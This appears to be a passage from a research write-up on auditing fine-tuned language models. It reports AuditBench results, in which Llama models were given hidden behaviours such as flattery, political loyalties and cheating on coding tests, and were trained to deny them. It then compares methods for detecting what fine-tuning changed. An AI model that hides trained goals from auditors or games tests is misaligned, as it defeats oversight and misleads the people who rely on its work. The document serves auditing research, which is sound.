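A method can produce good evidence that an auditor then fails to use. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation, in four ways, and trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, usually with one additional tool, and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

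| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's response | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another language model wrote a wide range of inputs for the agent and returned all the results. When the agent had to write its own inputs, the same three techniques did no better than conversation. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

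Tools that examine activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four points for models with stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

Sometimes the agent had the evidence but didn't understand it. One model had learned to cheat at programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. An SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty was harmful because the steered models confessed to misconduct they hadn't been trained to commit, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. The agent was Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when it was new, so a stronger agent might make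 fewer of these mistakes.

None of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues describe compares a model with its base model, so their results don't show how much a recovered reward would help. The results do suggest how to give one to an agent. An agent with only a scoring function would have to think of informative responses to score, and might not try. A better tool would sample responses to many varied prompts, rank the responses to each prompt by log-ratio, and show the agent the highest and lowest. It would also need to filter out changes unrelated to the behaviour, which could mislead the agent as the false confessions did.

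### Where a reward gives more and where it gives less

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | How researchers have checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | Both models' probabilities | A score for any response | Ranking new responses, finding planted behaviours |
| Reconstructed reward | Responses from both models | A separate scoring model | Comparison with the training reward, retraining |
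| Reading responses | Responses from both models | Hypotheses in words | Judging the hypotheses on new prompts |
| Persona headers | Responses from one model, a pretrained model, candidate descriptions | The description that fits best | Hidden instructions |
| Concept analysis of data | Preference data, an SAE | Concepts that training may teach | Training a model on the data |
| Crosscoders and difference SAEs | Both models' weights | Features to be labelled | Steering, planted behaviours |
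| Diff Interpretation Tuning | The fine-tuned model's weights, thousands of models with known changes | A short description | Planted topics and headlines |

Of these methods, only the two kinds of reward let an auditor score any response without a hypothesis about what changed, even a response that neither model would produce. A reconstructed reward is less reliable for such responses because it was not fitted to them.

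Researchers can also test a reconstructed reward by retraining the base model on it. This is most useful for simplified versions of the reward. For example, an auditor who believes that ten labelled features explain the fine-tuning could train on those ten alone and see which of the fine-tuned model's behaviours fail to appear. Retraining on the exact implicit reward would be uninformative, because the fine-tuned model is that reward's optimal policy by construction.

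Researchers can test explanations in words the same way by turning them into a reward. Chen and colleagues did this when they retrained models on objectives written in plain language. Researchers could also do it with the hypotheses that a language model generates from reading responses, to measure how much of the fine-tuning those hypotheses explain.

A reward does not show how a model produces its behaviour. The log-ratios between Gemma's pretrained and chat versions could show that the chat model refuses more often, but not that much of the change depends on what the model computes at the markers between turns. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour by editing activations, or to know whether it relies on a feature that existed before fine-tuning, has to examine the model's internal computations.

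A reward assigns scores to responses but doesn't include a written rule that explains the scores. For example, a flattering reply to an amateur physicist might score two points higher than a frank one, which would be consistent with a preference for flattery, agreement or longer replies. Someone still has to compare more responses, or have a language model do it, to find out which of these the model learned.
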